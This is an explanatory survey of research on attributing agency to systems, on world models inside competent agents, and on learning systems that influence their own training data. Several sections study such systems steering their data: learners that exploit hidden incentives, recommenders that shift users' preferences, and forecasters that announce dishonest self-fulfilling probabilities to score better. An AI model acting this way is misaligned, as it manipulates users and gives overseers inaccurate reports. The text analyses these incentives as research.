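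Every system has at least one permissible interpretation, because an observer can imagine a world where success is impossible whatever the system does, and in that world any behaviour is optimal. For a deterministic system, there is also always a teleo-environment in which its behaviour is the only optimal one, because the observer can imagine a world where any departure from it makes success impossible. A system that acts at random has no such teleo-environment. Its behaviour is a mixture of deterministic policies, and if the mixture is optimal, those policies are optimal too, so the random behaviour is never the only optimal one.

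Every policy is optimal for some reward function. Here the observer may choose the system's beliefs as well as its goal, which allows many more interpretations, and these may have little in common. McGregor and colleagues' *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), which contains the proofs, questions whether behaviour can separate agents from non-agents even in principle. This is a problem for Orseau and colleagues' method unless the observer restricts the possible goals in advance.

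McGregor and colleagues regard the many interpretations as a strength, because Dennett also thought that taking the intentional stance is a choice. But they acknowledge that their framework cannot identify which interpretations are worth using. It therefore lacks the part of Dennett's argument that distinguished the chess computer from the lectern.

### Value-laden filtering

If an interpretation is permissible now, it should lead to a permissible interpretation after the system has acted and received new information. McGregor and colleagues prove that to reach this later interpretation, the observer must update the attributed beliefs with Bayes' rule and also assume that success has not yet happened, even if it has. They call this *value-laden filtering*.

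A concrete version of their example shows why. A sender must get at least one warning to a colleague and can send two messages, but will never hear whether either arrived. The first message arrives with probability 0.9. If it does, the colleague leaves for the office, and if not, the colleague stays at home. The second message arrives if, and only if, it is sent to where the colleague is. After the first message, ordinary updating gives a probability of 0.9 that the colleague is at the office. But a second message sent there would arrive only if the first one had, so the chance that at least one warning arrives would remain 0.9. Sending it to the colleague's home raises that chance to 1. The best sender therefore acts as if the colleague were certainly at home.

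The observer can also keep ordinary belief updating and change the goal so that only the first success counts. The sender then believes that the colleague is probably at the office, but sees no point in warning them again. McGregor and colleagues prove that such a change is always possible. The same behaviour therefore fits either an odd belief with a simple goal or an ordinary belief with a goal that depends on the past, and the observer could not tell which is right by watching more of the behaviour.

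Real systems also have limited memory and computing power. McGregor and colleagues represent such limits by comparing a policy only with others in the class of policies that fit within them. A policy can therefore be optimal for a system without memory even if a system with memory would do better. Value-laden filtering still works if the class is closed under *splicing*, meaning that for any two policies in the class, it also contains the policy that follows the first until a particular history occurs and then switches to the second.

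Limits on memory can break this condition, as in the absent-minded driver problem. In a simple version, a driver must turn off at the second of two identical junctions but cannot remember whether they have passed the first. If they always turn off, they leave too early, and if they never turn off, they miss the exit. Their best policy is to turn off with probability ½ at each junction, which succeeds a quarter of the time. This policy is the best available at the start but not at the second junction, where turning off for certain would be better. The driver still turns off there only half the time, because they cannot tell which junction they have reached.

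An observer who updates the driver's beliefs by value-laden filtering would therefore mispredict what the driver does at the second junction. Similarly, a frozen policy that responds only to its latest observation may be the best policy of its kind for a task even though no beliefs updated by value-laden filtering fit its behaviour.

### Competence in many altered worlds

An observer who can invent the environment can attribute beliefs to anything. But Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that if the environment is real and a system has to do well in many altered versions of it, the system's behaviour determines an approximate causal model of that environment.

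Richens and Everitt point out that the older good regulator theorem of Roger Conant and Ross Ashby (1970) shows only that some optimal controller responds to each state of the system in a fixed way. That response could be the same for every state, so the controller need not have learned anything about the system. People have often credited the theorem with showing something stronger, that anything that controls a system well must contain a model of it.

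Richens and Everitt consider a decision that affects the agent's utility but not the environment, such as a diagnosis. The experimenter knows the utility function. The alterations to the environment are *local interventions*, which change a variable without regard to the values of other variables, for example by fixing, shifting or reversing its value. They also include hiding some of the agent's observations and choosing at random between several interventions. The agent learns which intervention is in force and must respond without practising in the altered environment. Its *regret* is the amount by which its expected utility falls short of the best possible.

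For almost all decision problems of this kind in which the best policy depends on the environment, they prove that

- if the regret is zero under every local intervention, the agent's choices determine the causal graph and all the probabilities for the variables that influence the utility, directly or indirectly;
- if the regret is at most δ, the choices determine an approximate causal model, whose error grows in proportion to δ when δ is small. Weak causal links may be missing from this model.

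The words "almost all" exclude special cases in which a variable makes no difference to the best choice. For example, one variable might affect only the spread of another, not its average. If the utility depends only on the average, no choice could reveal the first variable's influence.

They also prove the converse, that an accurate enough causal model is sufficient to find policies with low regret. In their example, a doctor moves to a ward where all the patients have received an unfamiliar drug. To make good decisions without first experimenting on them, the doctor has to know how the drug affects diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms. If the training data don't settle which of two variables causes the other, no learning method can guarantee low regret under all these interventions from those data alone without further assumptions.

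### Reading a model from a change of mind

The proof uses the points at which an agent changes its decision, and Levine illustrates these with a choice between two treatments. Suppose treatment A cures a patient with probability a if a hidden variable is 1, and treatment B cures with probability b if it is 0. Each treatment fails otherwise. The experimenter sets the hidden variable to 1 with probability α, tells the agent what α is, and watches which treatment it chooses. A cures with probability αa and B with probability (1 − α)b, so the agent is indifferent when

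αa = (1 − α)b, or b/a = α/(1 − α)

If the agent switches treatments at α = 0.4, the ratio b/a must be 0.4/0.6, or 2/3. This is the case, for example, if a is 0.9 and b is 0.6:

| Chance that the hidden variable is 1 | A cures | B cures | Better treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 18% | 48% | B |
| 0.4 | 36% | 36% | neither |
| 0.6 | 54% | 24% | A |

But an agent for which a is 0.6 and b is 0.4 would switch at the same point. Richens and Everitt's method finds a itself by comparing it with an outcome whose utility is already known. The experimenter sets the hidden variable to 1 with probability q, and otherwise makes B certain to work and A certain to fail. A then cures with probability qa and B with probability 1 − q. If the agent switches at q = 0.526, a is 0.474/0.526, or 0.9, and the earlier ratio gives b = 0.6.

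An agent with some regret may switch at slightly the wrong point. With these cure rates, an agent that waits until α = 0.45 before choosing A loses at most 7.5 percentage points in its chance of a cure. From its behaviour, the experimenter would estimate b/a as 0.82 instead of 0.67. If the permitted regret is halved, the switch can be only half as far from the correct point, so the error in the model shrinks with the regret.

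The same method can find which variables influence which. The experimenter fixes one variable, X, at 0 and then at 1, and each time uses switching points to calculate the probabilities of another variable, Y. If the probabilities differ between the two settings, X influences Y. Repeating the test with X and Y swapped shows whether Y influences X. Richens and Everitt tried the method on simulated agents in 1,000 randomly generated environments with two hidden variables. Levine lists an open problem, which is how many observations an experimenter would need if each one showed only a single action and not the agent's exact policy.

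If researchers rerun a training process in every altered environment, it also produces a good policy each time, so they could recover a causal model from the results. But the process may have contained no information about the alterations beforehand, since each run supplied new data. A frozen policy is given only which alteration is in force, so it must already contain the information it needs to adapt. The theorem therefore requires more of a frozen policy that adapts than of a learning process that does.

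### Many goals in one world

Richens and Everitt's theorem does not cover actions that change the environment, which reinforcement learning usually involves. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) credits Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) with extending the theorem to sequences of decisions. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) instead keep the environment the same and vary the goals.

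Their agent sees the full state of an environment with finitely many states, each of which it can reach from any other. It receives a goal consisting of up to n steps to complete in order, or a choice between several such sequences. The agent may fail more often than the best possible agent, but for every goal its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. With P for the true probability that a particular action in a particular state leads to a particular next state, the agent's policy determines an estimate with an error of at most

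√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If P is 0.5 and the agent is as good as possible at goals with 51 steps, the error is at most 0.1. The same limit holds for an agent that succeeds a tenth as often as the best one, if the goals have 501 steps. So even an agent that pursues long goals badly must have a good deal of information about the environment. It may still have almost no information about a rare event. If P is 0.01, the bound for the best agent at 51 steps is 0.02, twice the probability itself.

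The proof again relies on a switch in what the mouse tries to do. Suppose a mouse tries to step to the right from the middle of the ice and lands there with probability 0.75. It returns to the middle after each attempt until it has made 100. The experimenter sets it the goal of landing on the right either at most r times or more than r times, and designs the task so that the mouse's actions show which of the two it is pursuing. When r is small, the best mouse aims for more than r. As r increases, it switches to at most r when r reaches 75, the median number of successes. From this switch, the experimenter can estimate the probability of landing on the right as about 0.75 without measuring the ice. The mouse doesn't need to be good at every goal, since the proof uses only n goals for each probability.

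The result does not hold for myopic agents, which care only about the next step. To get to the right-hand side in one step, the mouse needs to know which action is more likely to take it there, but not how likely. Richens and colleagues prove that we cannot derive a useful bound on any of the probabilities from such an agent's policy, even if the policy is perfect. Planning over several steps is different because the agent has to weigh one uncertain route against another.

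Richens and colleagues also tested agents that broke the theorem's assumptions, training them on records of random behaviour in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. However much data the agents had, they failed completely at some goals of every length tested. The theorem guarantees nothing for such agents, but the recovered probabilities were still accurate on average. The average error also fell as the agents mastered longer goals, at about the same rate as the bound. Doing well on most goals may therefore be enough in practice, at least in small environments.

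*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that cannot see the full state, that act at random, or that can handle fewer goals. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* drops the assumption that the agent always knows its task and environment. An agent that has to work these out from experience must hold that information in its memory.

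Combining the two theorems, Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to changed environments requires strictly more knowledge of the world than achieving new goals in a familiar one. A robot that knows how its actions affect both the temperature of a room and the reading of a thermometer can reach any combination of the two that its actions can produce. It doesn't have to know which one causes the other until something changes the environment, such as someone warming the thermometer by hand.

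### A recoverable model need not be a stored one

These theorems concern the real environment, whereas the beliefs that Biehl and Virgo attribute to a system may be about an imaginary one. Richens and colleagues show that if the observer assumes an agent would act competently in the world as the agent believes it to be, even if not in the real one, the same procedure recovers the model the agent acts on, including its mistakes. But the observer must then assume from the start that the agent has such a model.

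In either case, the experimenter does much of the inference. The agent that switches treatments at 0.4 could consist of the single instruction "choose A if α is above 0.4, otherwise choose B". This instruction doesn't contain the ratio 2/3 or the ideas of a cure or a hidden cause. The experimenter calculates the ratio from the switching point, using an equation that requires knowing the utility function.

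Richens and colleagues say they have proved that the policy encodes a world model, but not that the agent uses it, for example to plan. Levine similarly points out that the causal theorem leaves open whether the agent represents the model at all. The theorems show that a system cannot behave competently in all the required situations without carrying the information, but it could carry that information in a form that nobody inspecting the system would recognise.

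### The lookup table

The extreme case is a lookup table, a list that gives an action for every possible history of observations. If someone copied a perfect planner's behaviour into such a table, the two would behave identically, so they would have the same MEG and satisfy the same world-model theorems. The table would also switch routes correctly when the effects of its actions changed, provided its entries covered the observations that revealed the change. Yet it would contain no planner or separate goal, and it would not calculate consequences.

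The table is the standard counterexample to the idea that anything that behaves like an agent must be built like one. *Agent structure problem*, an online account of this idea, credits Scott Garrabrant with raising it in a short 2019 post and calls it a "pre-formal conjecture". Being built like an agent usually means having a model of the world, a representation of what is valuable, and a process that uses the model to compare possible actions. John Wentworth (johnswentworth, 2022) brought the question wider attention in *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* and offered a bounty for progress. Wentworth uses the term *selection theorems* for results that would show what structure a system must have if some process has selected it for its behaviour. The world-model theorems do this only in part, since they show what information such a system must carry but not how it is organised.

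The usual reply to the counterexample is that the table is too big. With two possible observations at each step, a table for 20 steps needs about 2 million entries, and a table for 100 steps needs about 2.5 × 10³⁰. No neural network has that many parameters. A more careful version of the conjecture therefore covers only policies that are below a certain size and perform well across a wide range of environments. The question is then whether these policies have the structure of an agent. The size limit must be large enough to allow at least one such policy.

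A size limit forces a policy to exploit regularities in its task, but these may have nothing to do with planning. In a maze without loops, a robot that keeps its hand on the left wall always reaches the exit. This rule is very short and requires no map or comparison of routes. If the environments are too alike, selecting small and successful policies will favour tricks like this one. Likewise, the treatment rule "choose A if α is above 0.4" is shorter than a causal model with a program to reason from it.

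With more variety, the advantage may shift to the model. Suppose an environment has 30 variables with two values each, and an experimenter can leave each variable alone or fix it at either value. That makes about 200 trillion possible interventions, and a table needs an entry for each. If every variable has at most three direct causes, a causal model needs no more than 240 probabilities, plus the graph and a program for working out the best action. A small policy that copes with all the interventions would therefore plausibly use something like a model, though nobody has shown that every other short program would fail.

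A table that contains no agent may still have been produced by one. Something had to fill in the entries, and for a long task, the only practical way might be to run a planner and record its answers. A wider version of the conjecture therefore allows the agent structure to be either in the system itself or in the process that produced it. This resembles Kenton and colleagues' decision to count a thermostat together with its designers, and it raises the same difficulty for trained policies. Gradient descent can produce a competent policy without planning, so if agent structure exists in this case, it is more likely to be in the policy than in the training procedure. Behaviour alone cannot show whether a particular network has this structure, but researchers have found evidence of planning inside some trained networks.

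## Learning loops that come to influence their own data

In the earlier examples of gradient descent, the system's outputs could not change its training data. This is rarely true of systems in everyday use. A news recommender learns from clicks, but readers can click only on the articles it shows them, and what they read may change their later interests. The recommender's outputs therefore help create the data for its next update.

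*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) uses the term *auto-induced distributional shift* for a change in a learner's inputs that its own behaviour causes. Causing such a shift can be the purpose of a system. A good collision alarm makes collisions rarer, which changes the data it would learn from next. But a recommender could also raise its accuracy by driving away readers whose clicks are hard to predict, which few engineers would want.

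Whether training would produce such a recommender depends on more than the performance measure. Krueger and colleagues distinguish three things that can be true of an incentive:

- It is *present* if the behaviour would improve the learner's measured performance.
- It is *revealed* to a learner that would come to perform the behaviour more often than chance, given enough capacity and training. Otherwise it is *hidden*.
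- It is *pursued* if the learner actually performs the behaviour.

The task and the performance measure determine whether an incentive is present, but the learning algorithm helps determine whether it is revealed to the learner. Changing the algorithm can therefore reveal an incentive that previously had no effect on training, even if the loss or reward stays the same. A learner may also fail to pursue a revealed incentive because the behaviour is too hard to learn. Krueger and colleagues therefore built two tests so simple that a learner should pursue any incentive revealed to it.

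### A prediction that pays off one step later

In the supervised test, the learner has no inputs and predicts two numbers at every step. Both are random with mean 0. The second has variance 1. The first has variance σ², unless the learner's previous prediction for the second was above 0.5, in which case the first is exactly 0. The loss is the squared error.

The best prediction for each number taken separately is 0. Predicting just above 0.5 for the second number adds 0.5², or 0.25, to its expected squared error, but it makes the first number perfectly predictable at the next step. If the learner keeps to one prediction, its expected errors are as follows:

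| Prediction for the second number | Error on the first number | Error on the second number | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | σ² | 1 | 1 + σ² |
| just above 0.5 | 0 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

The incentive to steer exists whenever σ² is greater than 0.25. If σ² is 1, steering reduces the total error from 2 to 1.25.

Gradient descent on the current loss still settles around zero. The slope of the loss is 2(ŷ − y), where ŷ is the prediction of the second number and y is its actual value. This averages 2ŷ, so the average pull is towards zero whether the variance σ² is 1 or 1,000. A smaller variance reduces the error only one step later, on a different number, and by then the calculation treats that variance as given, so the incentive to reduce it exists but is hidden from gradient descent.

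### Playing against one's own past

The reinforcement test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which the learner plays against its own previous action. At each step it cooperates or defects, without observing what it did before, and receives one of these rewards:

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

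Defecting earns the learner 1/2 more now, whatever its previous action was, but 1 less at the next step, because it moves the learner from the lower row of the table to the upper one. A learner that always cooperates therefore earns 0 per step, one that always defects earns −1/2, and one that cooperates half the time earns −1/4 on average.

Krueger and colleagues trained myopic learners, which count only the present reward and so should defect. Designers make a learner myopic to hide from it any incentive to change its environment, since such a change can raise only later rewards. They therefore want the learner to defect, and cooperation would show that the incentive had not been hidden.

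When the myopic learners trained on their own, they almost always defected, and the learners in the supervised test almost never predicted above 0.5. Krueger and colleagues then added *population-based training*, a common method for finding good training settings. It trains many learners side by side and, after a fixed number of steps called the interval, ranks them by performance, replaces the worst fifth with copies of learners from the best fifth, and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. Gradient descent is the *inner loop*, which changes each learner's parameters, and the copying is the *outer loop*, which selects learners by their results.

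With this outer loop and a large population, learners often failed both tests, although the inner loop was as myopic as before and the loss and reward had not changed. The experiments used populations of 10, 100 and 1,000. In the reinforcement test, population-based training often produced cooperation, especially with larger populations and shorter intervals. A larger population is more likely to contain a learner that happens to cooperate unusually often, and a shorter interval gives the inner loop less time to push that learner back towards defection before the outer loop copies it.

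### How selection can favour cooperation

Krueger and colleagues propose two explanations. One is that the outer loop selects over more than a single step. Over ten steps, a learner that always defects gains 5 in reward compared with one that always cooperates, but loses 9 because of its earlier defections. To test this, they replaced the copying with an outer loop that adjusts parameters to increase the total reward over the interval. Cooperation appeared only when the interval was longer than one step. By the causal criterion, this outer loop counts as an agent, because it would stop favouring cooperation if defecting no longer reduced later rewards.

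But population-based training produced cooperation even with an interval of one step, when it ranked learners only by their latest reward. The other explanation is that a learner's current action is correlated with its previous one. A learner that is cooperating now was probably cooperating a step ago, so it is probably in the lower row of the table. An example based on one in the paper has five learners that always cooperate until one of them, A, switches to defection. After each step, a copy of the learner with the highest reward replaces the learner with the lowest. With no gradient descent or random adjustments, this happens:

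| Step | Learners defecting | Rewards | Replacement afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A 1/2, the rest 0 | B becomes a copy of A |
| 2 | A and B | A −1/2, B 1/2, the rest 0 | A becomes a copy of B |
| 3 | A and B | A and B −1/2, the rest 0 | A becomes a cooperator |
| 4 | B | A −1, B −1/2, the rest 0 | A becomes a copy of another cooperator |
| 5 | B | B −1/2, the rest 0 | B becomes a cooperator |

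Defection spreads to one other learner and then dies out. The procedure only compares the latest rewards, which are higher for learners that have been cooperating for a while than for learners that have been defecting for a while. It doesn't add up rewards over time or trace the effect of an action on a later reward.

The same correlation can mislead a single learner with no outer loop. *Q-learning* estimates the value of each action and usually takes the one with the higher estimate. In this experiment, it ignored all future reward and chose at random a tenth of the time. If the two rows of the table were equally common, the estimates would be 0 for defecting and −1/2 for cooperating, and the learner would defect. But while it mostly cooperates, an occasional defection earns 1/2, which raises the estimate for defecting. Once that estimate is higher, the learner defects several times in a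 row, earns −1/2 for most of these defections, and returns to cooperating when the estimate has fallen. In three of five runs, this kept the two estimates close together and cooperation at around 80–90 per cent.

This result is more fragile than the one for population-based training. In a larger set of 30 runs, which included those five, ten learners mostly cooperated. Every run started with the previous action set to cooperation and one artificial memory of a defection that earned −1/2. Without such a start, the learner always came to defect. Cooperation persisted in runs of 50,000 steps, but Krueger and colleagues had no proof that it would last.

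Economists have found similar behaviour in separate Q-learners that play against each other. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022) calls it *spontaneous coupling*. The learners' estimates tend to move together, which sustains cooperation even though neither learner monitors or punishes the other. Xu and Zhao (2024), in *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion*, prove that for two Q-learners without memory, in a class of games that includes the prisoner's dilemma, only mutual defection is stable in the long run if exploration is rare but never stops. Reaching it can take an extremely long time, which grows faster than exponentially with the weight the learners give to future reward. The learner in the reinforcement test played against itself and gave the future no weight, so the theorem doesn't settle whether that learner's cooperation would have ended. It does show that learners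 can cooperate for a long time before they settle into defection.

Cooperation alone is therefore weak evidence that a training process selects for long-run reward. The summed-reward experiment is stronger evidence, because cooperation disappeared when the interval was too short to include any later loss.

### Rotating learners between environments

Krueger and colleagues also tested a remedy called *context swapping*, which places several learners in separate copies of the same environment and moves each learner to the next copy after every step. If the five learners above had rotated, a lone defector would have left its bad state to another learner, entered a state produced by a different learner's cooperation, and earned 1/2 again. Cooperating would no longer raise a learner's reward relative to the others, and its current action would no longer indicate the state it was in.

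In both tests, rotation reduced steering nearly to the level of learners without an outer loop. The main exception was a population of ten with an interval of one step, where learners still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time. None of the Q-learners cooperated most of the time when they rotated.

The method requires more learners than steps in an interval, so that no learner returns to the same copy before the next selection. It also assumes that the copies do not influence one another and stay similar enough for the same behaviour to suit all of them. That assumption is reasonable for a game with two possible states but less so for a population of readers.

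### A simulated news recommender

Krueger and colleagues simulated a news site to see what such incentives might do in a less artificial task. The site had ten types of reader and ten types of article. At each step, a reader arrived, the recommender, a small neural network that learned to predict clicks, placed one article at the top, and the reader clicked on an article. Readers of that type then became more likely to return if the top article suited them and less likely if it did not. Either way, they became more interested in the top article's type. In each of 20 trials, the researchers trained 20 recommenders, with and without an outer loop that copied the most accurate ones every ten steps.

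With the outer loop, accuracy rose faster, and the site's visitors and their interests also changed faster. The readership usually narrowed to a single type of reader within a few hundred steps.

The readers would have changed even without the outer loop, because the researchers built change into the simulation, so they compared learners at the same level of accuracy. Learners with an outer loop caused more change than the others only above 60 per cent accuracy, and below that they caused less. Krueger and colleagues suggest that only fairly strong learners can take advantage of the incentive. However, accuracy is partly a result of the shift, since one type of reader is easier to predict than ten, so comparing learners at equal accuracy doesn't cleanly separate better prediction from steering. The two simple tests are more convincing because the steering is directly visible in them.

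In this simulation, rotation slowed learning when there was no outer loop and made little difference to the shift when there was one. Krueger and colleagues think the method doesn't suit this task because each copy of the site develops its own readership, so a recommender that has adapted to one copy may do badly in the next.

A recommender can have an incentive to influence its users without an outer loop if its own objective covers many steps. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) argues that training for long-term results gives a recommender a direct incentive to change users' preferences so that they are easier to satisfy. In its simulations, recommenders that also optimised for keeping preferences within "safe shifts" could avoid manipulation and still generate engagement.

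### Stable points and optimal points

Many systems influence their data without any outer loop or long-term objective, and engineers retrain them as new data arrive. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) analyses where this leads, and calls a prediction *performative* if it affects the outcome it predicts. If a bank predicts that a borrower will default, for example, it may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

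They define two kinds of parameter setting. With θ for the parameters and D(θ) for the data that result from using them,

- θ is *performatively stable* if no other parameters have a lower loss on D(θ), so that retraining on those data changes nothing;
- θ is *performatively optimal* if its loss on D(θ) is the lowest that any parameters achieve on the data they themselves produce.

One of their examples shows how these can differ. Suppose people belong to two groups of equal size. A model gives the first group a probability of ½ + θ for some outcome and the second group ½ − θ. The prediction influences the outcome, so the true probabilities are ½ + (0.2 + 0.2θ) and ½ − (0.2 + 0.2θ). If θ starts at 0, repeated retraining moves it to 0.2, 0.24, 0.248 and so on towards 0.25. At 0.25, the model gives the first group a probability of 0.75, which is correct, and the expected squared error is 0.1875.

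With θ at 1/3, the error is slightly lower, at 0.1833. This is the optimal model, but it predicts 0.83 for the first group when the true probability is 0.77, whereas the stable model's predictions match the true probabilities. The exaggeration makes the predictions somewhat less accurate, but it also pushes outcomes closer to certainty, which makes them easier to predict.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, a later survey of the field, explain the gap by splitting the loss of a new model into two parts:

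loss after deployment = loss on the current data + change in loss because the data change

They call reducing the loss on the current data *learning*, and changing the data so that the loss falls *steering*. In the example, at θ = 0.25, the slope from learning is zero and the slope from steering is −0.1, so increasing θ would lower the total loss. Retraining does only the learning, so it leaves out the slope from steering. To include it, engineers would need to know how people would respond to a model that nobody has used yet, and the current data generally don't show this.

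Retraining may never settle. Perdomo and colleagues describe a case in which the outcome is 0 whenever the prediction is at least ½ and 1 whenever it is lower, so retraining alternates forever between predicting 1 and 0. They prove that retraining converges to a single stable point if the loss is smooth and curved enough and the data respond weakly enough to the model. They also prove that stable and optimal points lie close together when the loss is curved enough and neither the loss nor the data respond too strongly. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, stress that in other cases a stable model can be far from optimal. They develop algorithms that directly reduce the loss after deployment, so engineers who use them are deliberately steering the data the model will face.

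### Settling without steering

In the supervised test of Krueger and colleagues, predicting zero for both numbers is the stable point. Suppose retraining starts from the lower-loss arrangement, in which the prediction for the second number is just above 0.5. In the resulting data, the first number is always 0 and the second still averages 0. The best fit to those data is zero for both, so retraining immediately switches to that prediction. If σ² is 1, the total error rises from 1.25 to 2 and stays there.

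The process reduces the loss on any fixed set of data. But it doesn't use its influence on the data to reduce the loss further, and if it starts with such a reduction, it undoes it. An observer who saw the process return to zero from every starting point might miss this and conclude that it was pursuing a low loss.

Where there are several stable points, as *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes there can be, the starting point may determine which one retraining reaches. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper's AI that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers withdraw their money partly because of the forecast. With p for the announced probability, the actual probability is

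p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

An announced forecast of 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9 is correct. If the newspaper repeatedly replaces its forecast with the probability that the last forecast produced, the forecasts fall to 0.1 when the first is 0.5 and rise to 0.9 when the first is 0.7. A forecast of exactly 0.6 does not change, but any small departure from it grows.

| Announced probability | Actual probability | Expected squared error |
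|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.24 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.946 | 0.054 |

A forecaster that minimised its squared error and took its own influence into account would announce that a run was certain. That forecast is wrong, but it makes a run so likely that its error is smaller than that of any honest forecast. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never honest, apart from forecasts that rule out some outcome entirely. They suggest that a system that merely settles on a stable forecast could be safer, because its forecasts are honest and which one it settles on depends on facts such as the starting point, not on the score.

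Forecasts that are repeatedly wrong in the direction that makes outcomes easier to predict are a sign of steering. Accurate forecasts don't indicate steering, even if they helped bring about what they predicted.

### A recommender that had stopped learning

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) reports a field experiment on a large Chinese short-video platform. In a 2022 campaign, celebrities recorded short videos telling people to go to sleep. For a randomly chosen tenth of users, the platform raised the ranking of these videos between 1 and 5 a.m. until one had appeared in the user's feed. The researchers compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others.

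The campaign increased late-night use by 14.75 per cent and overall use by 2.18 per cent, and the increase lasted for weeks after the platform stopped promoting the videos. Luo and colleagues attribute this to the recommender, which had underestimated some users' interest in celebrity content. It rarely showed them any, so it received too little information to correct the mistake. The researchers call this an *inaction zone*. The campaign produced the missing data, and the recommender then showed more celebrity content.

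On this account, the recommender had settled at a point where people used the app less than they might have, and ordinary retraining did not move it away. The actor that always took the higher-scored action was stuck for the same reason. A system good at steering towards engagement would have found the gap itself. Once the recommender had the data, it adapted in a way that increased use, although the people who ran the campaign intended the opposite.

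Because assignment was random, the campaign very likely caused the increase. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that real data also shift because of seasons, markets and policies. Here, these affected both groups alike. The recommender's role is less certain, because the experiment randomised the promotion and not the later update. Some users may simply have formed a habit. Changes in the feeds' content support the researchers' explanation, but a stronger test would promote the videos to two groups and exclude one group's responses from the recommender's training data. Outsiders can seldom run such a test. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) notes that platform policies and short observation periods limit field experiments, while simulations rely on assumptions that may not hold in real use.

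### Models trained on their own outputs

Retraining can also converge when a system has a strong influence on its data. In *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, Hardt (2026) considers outcomes that depend partly on the model's last prediction and partly on something the model cannot affect, such as the quality of a video. Suppose clicks depend 90 per cent on how prominently a platform displays an item and 10 per cent on its quality. Each round of retraining removes a tenth of the remaining difference between the model's predictions and the item's quality. After 20 rounds, about 12 per cent of the original difference is left. If the model's influence is stronger still, retraining can diverge, but a penalty on large predictions makes it converge to values that at least rank the items correctly.

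Despite the paper's title, no part of this process has to look for quality. The model's own influence shrinks a little in each round, while the influence of quality is added again.

The same calculation applies to a language model that trains on a mixture of human text and its own output. If nine-tenths of the text in each round is its own, the remaining error shrinks by a tenth per round. With no human text, Hardt's model does not change. These results assume unlimited data and a perfect fit. With limited data, a phrase that should appear in 1 per cent of texts has a 37 per cent chance of being missing from a sample of 100, and a model that fits that sample exactly will never produce the phrase again. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes a loop without real data as ending in a single outcome, and a mixed loop as safe only while the share of synthetic data stays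 below a limit that depends on the task.

A model that has collapsed to one outcome can predict its own training data perfectly, so its loss is as low as possible. The low loss is a side effect of the collapse and plays no part in causing it. Sampling removes rare phrases by chance, and it would remove them just as often if their absence made the remaining text harder to predict. A low loss alone therefore doesn't show that the loop steered towards data that were easy to predict.

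This changes if somebody selects the outputs that go into the next round. Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025), in *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, analyse models that retrain on real data and on their own earlier outputs, selected by people with differing preferences. They prove that such loops converge under some conditions and also find cases of instability. In a curated loop, the outputs people like more have more influence on the next round. Like the copying in population-based training, this curation selects by results, even if each round of training only fits the model to its data.

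## Trained policies that plan and adapt after their weights are fixed

All of these loops stop adapting once nobody updates the parameters (also called *weights*), and Kenton and colleagues do not generally count a frozen policy as an agent. But a policy with a memory can record what its actions have led to and act differently as a result, while its weights stay fixed.

### How a network with fixed weights can learn

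A *recurrent network* carries a set of numbers, its *activations*, from one step to the next. At every step, the fixed weights combine the old activations with the new input to produce new activations and an action. Suppose a very small network has one activation, h, and chooses between left and right, only one of which pays. Let x be 1 if the last trial favoured left, either because the network went left and received a reward or because it went right and received nothing. Let x be −1 if the last trial favoured right. The network goes left when h is above zero, and it updates h by

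h(new) = 0.8 h(old) + 0.2 x

If choosing left has been rewarded for a long time, h is close to 1. When the reward moves to the right, h falls to 0.60, 0.28, 0.02 and then −0.18, so the network switches after four unrewarded trials. The weights 0.8 and 0.2 have not changed. They act as a learning rule, and h stores what has been learned.

*Transformers*, the networks behind today's language models, can do something similar because at each step they can use a record of the earlier steps, called the *context*. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes agents that use their context to solve new tasks without changing their parameters. It reports the hypothesis that such networks run a reinforcement learning algorithm, possibly one not yet known, as they process their inputs.

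### Training across many tasks

In the example, a person chose the weights 0.8 and 0.2. *Meta-reinforcement learning* finds weights of this sort by training one network on many related tasks. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, did this with a small recurrent network and bandit problems with two arms:

1. At the start of each episode, they drew a new payout probability for each arm and reset the network's activations.
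2. The network chose an arm 100 times. Before each choice it received its previous choice, the resulting reward and the number of the trial.
3. An actor-critic algorithm adjusted the weights to increase the total reward.
4. They repeated this for 20,000 episodes.
5. They then set the learning rate to zero and tested the network on 300 new episodes.

Neither arm is better on average across episodes, so a fixed preference for one yields no more reward on average than choosing at random. Training can improve the weights only by making the network's choices depend on the rewards it has received since the episode began.

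With its weights frozen, the network lost less reward through wrong choices than two standard bandit algorithms, UCB and Thompson sampling, but more than the Gittins index, which is optimal for this problem. These results are averages over the best five of 100 training settings, so they show what the method can achieve rather than its typical performance. Without the reward as an input, the network did no better than chance.

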